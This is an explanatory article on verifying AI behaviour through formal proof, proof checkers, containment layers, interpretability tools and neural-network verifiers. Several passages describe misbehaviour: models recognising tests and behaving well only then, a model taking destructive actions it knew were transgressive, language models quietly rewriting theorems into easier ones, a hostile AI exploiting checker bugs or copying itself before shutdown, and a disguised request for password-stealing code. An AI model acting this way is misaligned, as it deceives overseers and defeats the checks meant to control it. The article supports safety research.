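# Verifying AI behaviour: inspection, formal proof, isolation and the off switch

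## What it would mean to verify an AI's behaviour

Verifying an AI system's behaviour means establishing what the system will and will not do, on grounds that still hold if the system, or the company that built it, is mistaken or lying. Engineers have long done this for chip designs and small pieces of critical software. No one yet knows whether it can be done for an AI more capable than the people checking it. Researchers have approached the problem by studying the model's internals, proving theorems about the model or about the software and hardware around it, cutting its connections to the outside world, and keeping a switch that stops it.

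*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gave the question its present form. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who had been writing about safe autonomous machines for a decade. They claimed that mathematical proof is the only path to highly capable AI that humans can be sure of controlling. Judging that claim requires a few ideas from computer science, most of them simple but easy to mix up.

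### Why a trained network is hard to read

An auditor can find the line in a payroll program where somebody wrote a rule such as "pay hours beyond forty at time and a half". A neural network has no such line. It turns numbers representing the input into numbers representing the output through a long chain of arithmetic, and the result depends on its parameters, the numbers it multiplies and adds along the way. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these parameters. It starts from more or less random values, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times.

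Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, and about 17 billion of them take part in producing each token (a word or piece of a word), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Meta lets anyone download and inspect all of the parameters, but a single one means almost nothing by itself, and no document records what any group of them is for.

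Developers accept this because it makes learning possible. As Tegmark and Omohundro explain, a small change to a parameter makes a small change to the error, so training can use the slope of the error to find changes that reduce it. A search through all possible Python programs can't do this because there is no such slope.

### Testing, inspecting and proving

Testing means running a system on some cases and looking at what comes out. It is good at finding faults but poor at showing that there are none, which is Tegmark and Omohundro's complaint about "evals", the test suites that AI developers run on their models. The same limit applies in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. Computers have checked enormous numbers of these points and found every one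 on the line. As NewsBricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* explains, no number of such checks could establish the hypothesis, while a single point off the line would have refuted it. Testing an AI system adds another difficulty, because a capable and hostile one could behave well on whatever cases it expects people to check.

Inspection means examining how a system works internally to produce its outputs. For the payroll program, this means reading the source code. For a neural network, it means mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the parameters and internal activity what computations the network performs. Inspection can find things that no test triggered, such as a rule that takes effect only on a certain date, but it relies on someone reading the whole mechanism correctly.

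Proving something about a system means deriving, from an exact description of it, a statement about every case the description covers. When this is done for hardware and software, it is called formal verification. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may differ from the model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. A revision of physics is probably a smaller worry than a model that leaves out a loose cable or an inattentive technician, which would fail in the same way much sooner.

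### What a proof is a proof of

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and will accept it only with a proof that it meets the specification "the output list is in ascending order". They receive a program with a valid proof, but the program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The proof is valid because an empty list has no two elements out of order, so it counts as being in ascending order.

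The repair is to add "and contains the same elements as the input". Even this needs care. On a loose reading, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, which is a pity if the numbers are payments. Written out properly, the specification has two conditions:

- for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the number at *i* is no larger than the number at *j*;
- every number occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

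There are about 2 × 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit numbers, too many to test, but a short proof can cover all of them and every longer list too. Suppose a program takes the input numbers one at a time and inserts each into the output just before the first larger number there, or at the end if there is none. The output starts empty, so it is in order. If it is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards, with exactly that one number added. Both conditions therefore hold after every insertion, through to the end of any finite list.

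Even the repaired specification leaves things out, and a proof doesn't cover what its specification omits. This specification doesn't limit how long the program may take or rule out posting a copy of the list on the internet while it sorts.

AI-written proofs have already caused problems of this sort. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned a mailing list on system safety about language models that rewrite the original statement into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent (sometimes they aren't). People can also create a mismatch between what was proved and what is claimed. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described the result as part of a famous prize problem. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the official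 description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had established, unless it comes with further properties. The post didn't challenge the machine-checked proof, only whether it proved the theorem described in the press release.

A faulty specification for "sort this list" can be repaired, but nobody has a specification for "do not harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this and suggest starting with properties that are easy to write down, such as the requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

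### Why an untrusted AI can supply the proof

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. Finding one is hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Breaking the problem into parts makes the search much smaller. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search faces 2^40 possibilities, about a trillion, but if the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million in all. Seeing where to split it takes mathematical skill.

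Checking a formal proof takes no skill, because a small program called a proof checker can go through the steps and confirm that each one follows. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the checker for Metamath, one of the older systems for writing formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

Checking a proof can take far less time than finding it, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's AI model Claude. It had taken about six weeks, ran to 17 million lines in the proof language Lean, and contained arguments that Alpöge did not yet fully understand, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT then ran it through two checkers written independently of Lean's own. One accepted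 it in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Human refereeing had failed on far smaller proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on it but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

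None of this requires anyone to trust Claude, because a proof checker tests only whether each step follows from the ones before. A valid proof is just as good if its author is dishonest. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of course notes on proof assistants, calls this arrangement "untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base". Tegmark and Omohundro base their whole scheme on it, allowing the AI to write the program and the proof but not the checker.

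### What is left to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but is not proved. For the sorting program, it includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the processor that runs them. It does not include the AI that wrote the program, because the purpose of the proof is to make trusting that AI unnecessary.

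A hostile author will attack whatever is on the list. The Lean reference manual gives a procedure for such cases, which include "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large prizes. Someone the user trusts writes down the theorem. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, in case the files contain malicious code. It exports the proof as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox, including whether it proves the theorem as written. According to the manual, the user still has to trust that the theorem statement is correct and that the sandbox holds.

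The checker must be correct too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, turned out to have a bug that let false proofs through, even with comparator in use. Ramana Kumar, who found the bug, used it to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about whole numbers. The usual answer to bugs is to run several independently written checkers, because two of them are unlikely to share a flaw, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. This reasoning is sound for accidental errors but weaker against an adversary, who can exploit a different flaw in each checker. Nanoda, one of the checkers that later accepted the Riemann proof, did not have the kernel's bug. But Lean's developers acknowledge in their notice that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda at the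 same time.

One response is to prove things about the checker. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound, according to the joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). We then have to trust set theory and the machine running the checker, which are both better things to trust. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof could see the cheat, but it also records its author's bet that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Even if that happens, checkers are small and people can keep strengthening them, whereas specifications for AI systems are likely to get longer.

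### Proofs about the AI and proofs about its surroundings

"This network will never request the deletion of a file" is a claim about an AI, and proving it requires reasoning about what billions of parameters do on every possible input. "No deletion request from this network will ever reach the disk" is a claim about the containment layer, the ordinary software that the AI's every action must pass through. A proof of this second claim covers every request the network could make and doesn't require anyone to examine the network itself.

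However, such a guarantee covers only the layer itself. If the layer passes text to a human operator, a proof that it does so correctly doesn't establish whether the text could persuade the operator to delete the file.

The value of a proof also depends on which property of the AI it establishes. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, so a provider cannot quietly substitute a cheaper model. The reply may still be false or dangerous. Help Net Security reports that the team also does not guarantee that its paper, its formal statement in Lean and its running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand.

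### The 2023 proposal and three demands

Tegmark and Omohundro rely mostly on controls around the AI. They consider the insides of language models too messy to verify easily, and expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, turn them into ordinary software, and attach to each program a proof that it meets its specification (proof-carrying code). Humans, with AI assistance, would keep charge of the specifications. Chips would not run a program without a valid proof, and "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware enforces before an action can go ahead, would govern drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. A terrorist group using AI to make a virus would then fail at every stage: the design software would not produce the virus, the synthesiser would not start, and the drones would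 not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components did not exist when they wrote. One was AI that finds hard proofs, which has since been developed. The best evidence for it in 2023 was a system that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's library.

The debate since then has centred on three demands: that a system be isolated, that it be proved safe, and that humans be able to shut it off. The proposal calls for proof of safety and a version of the off switch, in which chips stop working when an authority stops issuing them short-lived digital tokens. It does not ask for an air gap (having no network connection to the outside), which is a much older practice in computer security.

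Requiring an AI to be "isolated", "proved safe" or fitted with an "off switch" is too loose to ensure safety, just as requiring a sorting program's output to be in ascending order is too loose to ensure a correct sort, since a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A requirement for isolation must list the channels it covers, including memory sticks and the person reading the screen. A requirement for proof must specify the property to be proved and whether the theorem concerns the model or the containment layer. A machine that halts when someone presses a button meets the literal requirement for an off switch even if it copied itself elsewhere the night before.

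## Reading a network's internal workings

Nobody can yet read a capable neural network as easily as an auditor can read a payroll program. If they could, a disposition to cause harm would be visible before the system did anything, and there would be less need for air gaps and off switches. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers can read parts of some networks and have measured roughly how much they are missing.

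### From activity to features

Recording what happens inside a network is easier than understanding it. A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the text, and updates the list layer by layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each position using units called neurons. Anyone who has the model's parameters can run it and save all of these numbers.

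The numbers are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others. When only one concept is present, a reading along either of the other directions gives minus a half, which a threshold at zero removes. When two are present, each reads at half strength, so this works well for concepts that rarely occur together.

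A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on saved activations. It rewrites each list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, and the entries in this dictionary are called features. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (a penalty on feature activity),

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *λ* sets the price of activity. The squared term favours accuracy, while the penalty favours using few features at a time. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers label a feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".

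These labels are guesses, and often too broad. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". They expected a feature for saying "during" to be active on all twelve, but no single feature was active on every prompt.

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but doesn't show how the model gets from one state to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that the transcoder's features can replace the layer. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about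 235 were active on a typical token.

A newer method does not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into English text and another to turn the text back into the activation. This text is much easier to read than a list of features. However, the training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction and does not directly reward truth, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

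### One circuit from input to output

A list of active features doesn't explain an answer until someone works out how the features affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoder features to build a "replacement model". For each prompt, they then copy the attention patterns from the original model and add "error nodes" at each token and layer. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, these nodes supply everything the transcoders fail to capture. The patched version therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, which is no evidence that the features are right.

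In the patched version, one feature's direct effect on another is its activity multiplied by a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and its link to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2. The sum of all contributions determines whether "say Austin" becomes active. An attribution graph shows every feature, error node and link, and can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Researchers prune it to the parts that most affect the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

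Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly finishes the sentence with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained a chain of steps:

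- the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas;
- the word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features for saying the name of a capital;
- the Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features for saying "Austin".

It also contained a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so both explanations were partly right.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. They then used a similar prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the Dallas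 prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the technique holds activity in the earlier layers at chosen values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

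### How much of the model such accounts explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one about Dallas. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers can measure the shortfall by removing the error nodes and running the features alone. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model, using text where the original model had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. Their best replacement model chose the same token half the time. Barez and colleagues also put the match at about 50% in their survey of November 2026. The mismatch arises partly because small errors compound from layer to layer. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude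 3.5 Haiku.

Agreement can be much higher on narrow material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, measured on small sets of prompts about how AI agents use memory. This result reflects the choice of prompts as much as the method, so it is weak evidence of how well the same replacement would do on unusual text.

Other scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. If we trace the influences on an answer backwards, every path ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to the prompt. For a representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with their cross-layer design and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes,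 and it was 0.80 for the cross-layer design. This score is more lenient because it counts each link separately, whereas gaps accumulate along a path. A chain of two links that are each 80% explained is only 64% explained from end to end.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for a newer design, tested on 100 prompts. The earlier design was tested on different prompts, so comparing the scores doesn't measure progress. In both tests, more than a third of the influence on the answer comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. The unexplained part also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes earlier circuits, built from sparse autoencoders, in which removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuits that researchers interpreted in that work scored 0.21 for faithfulness, on a scale where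 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

The patched version could match the original's output perfectly and still use a different mechanism. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activity of both versions and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancy grew over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be far off.

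Inputs unlike the transcoder's training text, which are the kind an attacker would choose, cause worse problems. In one test, a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code to search for passwords, with scrambled capitalization to disguise the request. The model refused, but nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

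The method also misses some of the model's computation on ordinary text. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" to a feature active at the correct option but did not show how the model had identified that option, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Later extensions can trace some of these attention steps. A graph also normally leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because features for a familiar name suppress its "can't answer" features, and a graph of only the active features would miss this.

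### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can train networks that are easier to read instead of building better tools for ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights (the parameters that connect one unit to another) and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept across many units.

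They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other unit at its average value. They did the same for an ordinary "dense" model that was equally good at predicting code overall. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller.

One of the circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string. The mark must be the same type, single or double, as the one that opened the string. Early in the network, one unit signals that a token contains a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark, then copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network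 outputs. Across the tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the network frozen, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed only the circuits.

Gao and colleagues understood the circuit well enough to predict the model's mistakes. They found that the model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as though it were flat. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. The explanation therefore held up on inputs it was not built from, which is much better evidence than a high score on familiar ones.

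Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not get far past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable, whereas Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters. They studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, which is not true of dense models.

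Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable ones, and suggest using them to study dense models instead. They trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the sparse and dense models. When they flipped the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Training a sparse model only on cases of a particular behaviour, such as deception, might be practical even for a large system, though nobody has shown that it would capture everything relevant.

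### What inspection can certify

Some researchers hope that interpretability could reliably expose an AI's bad intentions, because a deceptive AI can give its examiners whatever answers they want, but faking the computation behind those answers should be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to agree.

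Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, now considers the argument one-sided because it applies a strict standard to behavioural testing but leaves out equally deep weaknesses in interpretability. Superposition and the errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions even if the AI doesn't try to disguise its internal activity. Nanda tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doesn't expect any current approach to achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people, but is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might achieve. In the meantime, interpretability is worth having as one defence among several because it may catch things other methods miss.

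Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late November 2025, announced that Nanda's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The approximation error in methods such as sparse autoencoders showed "no signs of going away". When researchers disable one component of a network, others compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team's prediction that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers also turned out to be mostly false. A commenter on the paper objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important basic research, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't either. That is a fair defence of funding ambitious work, but it doesn't help anyone decide this year whether a particular model is safe.

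The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that in experiments like this, the altered behaviour could be a side effect of the intervention. Still, the experiment showed that the 0% was not to be trusted, without requiring a full account of how the model works. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, also covers tests of this kind in longer simulated conversations.

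Anthropic's safety assessments in 2026 have also used interpretability as a source of leads and supporting evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes experiments with attribution graphs and sparse-autoencoder features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". During the same audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it took a situation for a test, although its written output didn't mention this. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic looked at features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was "aware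 that these actions are transgressive". It would be hard to tell from a behavioural test alone whether the model had this awareness or had simply made a mistake.

None of this amounts to certification, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does. A central claim of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, and the alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

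### Why finding nothing is not enough

A search can prove that a model contains a harmful mechanism by finding one, but finding none only makes such a mechanism less likely. Suppose we initially put the chance of one at 10%, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would detect a harmful mechanism 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%.

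Nobody knows how often these methods would detect a harmful mechanism in a real model. Researchers have trained hidden goals into models, and in some cases colleagues who weren't told the goals have found them. But the success rate for planted goals may not carry over to goals that arise in ordinary training, or to backdoors designed to be undetectable. Coverage scores don't measure the detection rate either. Even with a replacement score of 0.9, a rare harmful mechanism could lie in the other tenth, or be inactive on every prompt anyone has examined.

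Nanda asks whether we would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure that we had not missed a deceptive circuit. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests running only the part we understand. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a replacement from that part and discard the rest, along with anything hiding there. The suggestion is clever because it avoids having to prove a negative. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that it might work under a stricter definition of "understand", but notes that features can carry information in their exact numerical values, which the labels ignore, and that many individually sensible features might combine into something nobody foresaw. The approach is also a long way off. Another participant knew of no explanation that covered more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of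 a model it was about, and a replacement that picks the right next token half the time would be a poor substitute for the original. As long as people run the original, ruling out a harmful mechanism requires a proof about the network itself, showing a limit on what the part they do not understand can do on any input.

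## Mathematical proofs about a trained network

Researchers can already prove limits on what some networks do across a whole range of inputs, without understanding how the networks work. These networks are tiny beside a modern language model, and the properties are simple. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form of the task. Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output on input *x*. Choose a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of safe outputs, and show that

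for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim or find a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*.

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and picks one of five pieces of advice. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here *X* is a box, with a range for each measurement.

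Another common property is robustness, which means small changes to an input make only small changes to the output. A network *f* is robust around an image *x̂* if ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every input *x* with ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* and *δ* are small numbers.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

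- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The function max(0, *z*), called a ReLU, is one of the most common in neural networks. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 3.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with the range it could lie in. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same goes for *h*₂, so *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose, since the real maximum is 2. The two units can't both reach 2 at once, because *h*₁ does so only when *x*₂ is 1 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same *x*₂.

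Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 1, so *h*₂ is at most 1 and *y* is at most 2 + 1 = 3. If *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, the same argument works with *h*₁ and *h*₂ swapped. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. Cutting the range of *x*₂ into *n* equal slices gives a bound of 2 + 2/*n*, so proving that *y* ≤ 2.01 takes 200 slices, and the bound stays above 2 however many slices are used.

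A better bound needs no splitting. For *z* between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line *z*/2 + 1. So *h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels *x*₂ and gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Carrying bounds like these through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation.

When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split on the units instead of the inputs. Each unit is either on and passes *z* through, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula. With both on, *y* = 2*x*₁. With only *h*₁ on, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and with only *h*₂ on, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With neither on, *y* = 0. None of these can exceed 2, so checking these four cases proves that the maximum is exactly 2. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

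### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Every extra unit can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, can have up to 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking nearly all of them. Some units are on (or off) for every input in *X* and need no splitting, and if the bound for one branch proves the property there, the verifier doesn't need to split that branch further.

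This pruning is not guaranteed to work. In their 2017 paper *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Another is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" can each be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

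A network can encode such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit for each clause, plus a few more to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, can output zero failures if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

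The worst case may not be typical, though. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Tools have improved greatly on older problems such as ACAS Xu. When ACAS Xu was new, some of its properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 of its problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

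The results for α,β-CROWN show what makes a network hard to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% (18 problems) |
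| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62% |

Larger networks are not always harder to verify. The competition's winner had much more trouble with the vision transformers, which are among the smaller networks, than with image generators up to a thousand times larger that have only five varying inputs. Transformers, including language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as the multiplications inside attention.

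The vision transformers were also simplified, with two or three layers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. They also removed the easiest problems, so 62% understates what α,β-CROWN can do on such networks. But the tool made no progress on this benchmark, since it had solved 62.5% the year before. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, scored 100% in 2026. That score deserves some caution, because the designers had also removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, and a tool that always answered "property holds" would have scored just as well.

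Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG16 and more than five million times as many as the vision transformers. The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes. Most of the image problems concern tiny changes to one picture. For the transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A safety property for a language model would have to cover every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

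A language model also feeds each token it writes back in as input. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa describe how verifiers "unroll" a similar loop in recurrent networks by making a separate copy of the looping layer for each time step. For a 500-token reply, this would mean 500 linked copies of the model. Their review of 46 studies lists scaling to large models as a persistent gap and language models as a subject for future research.

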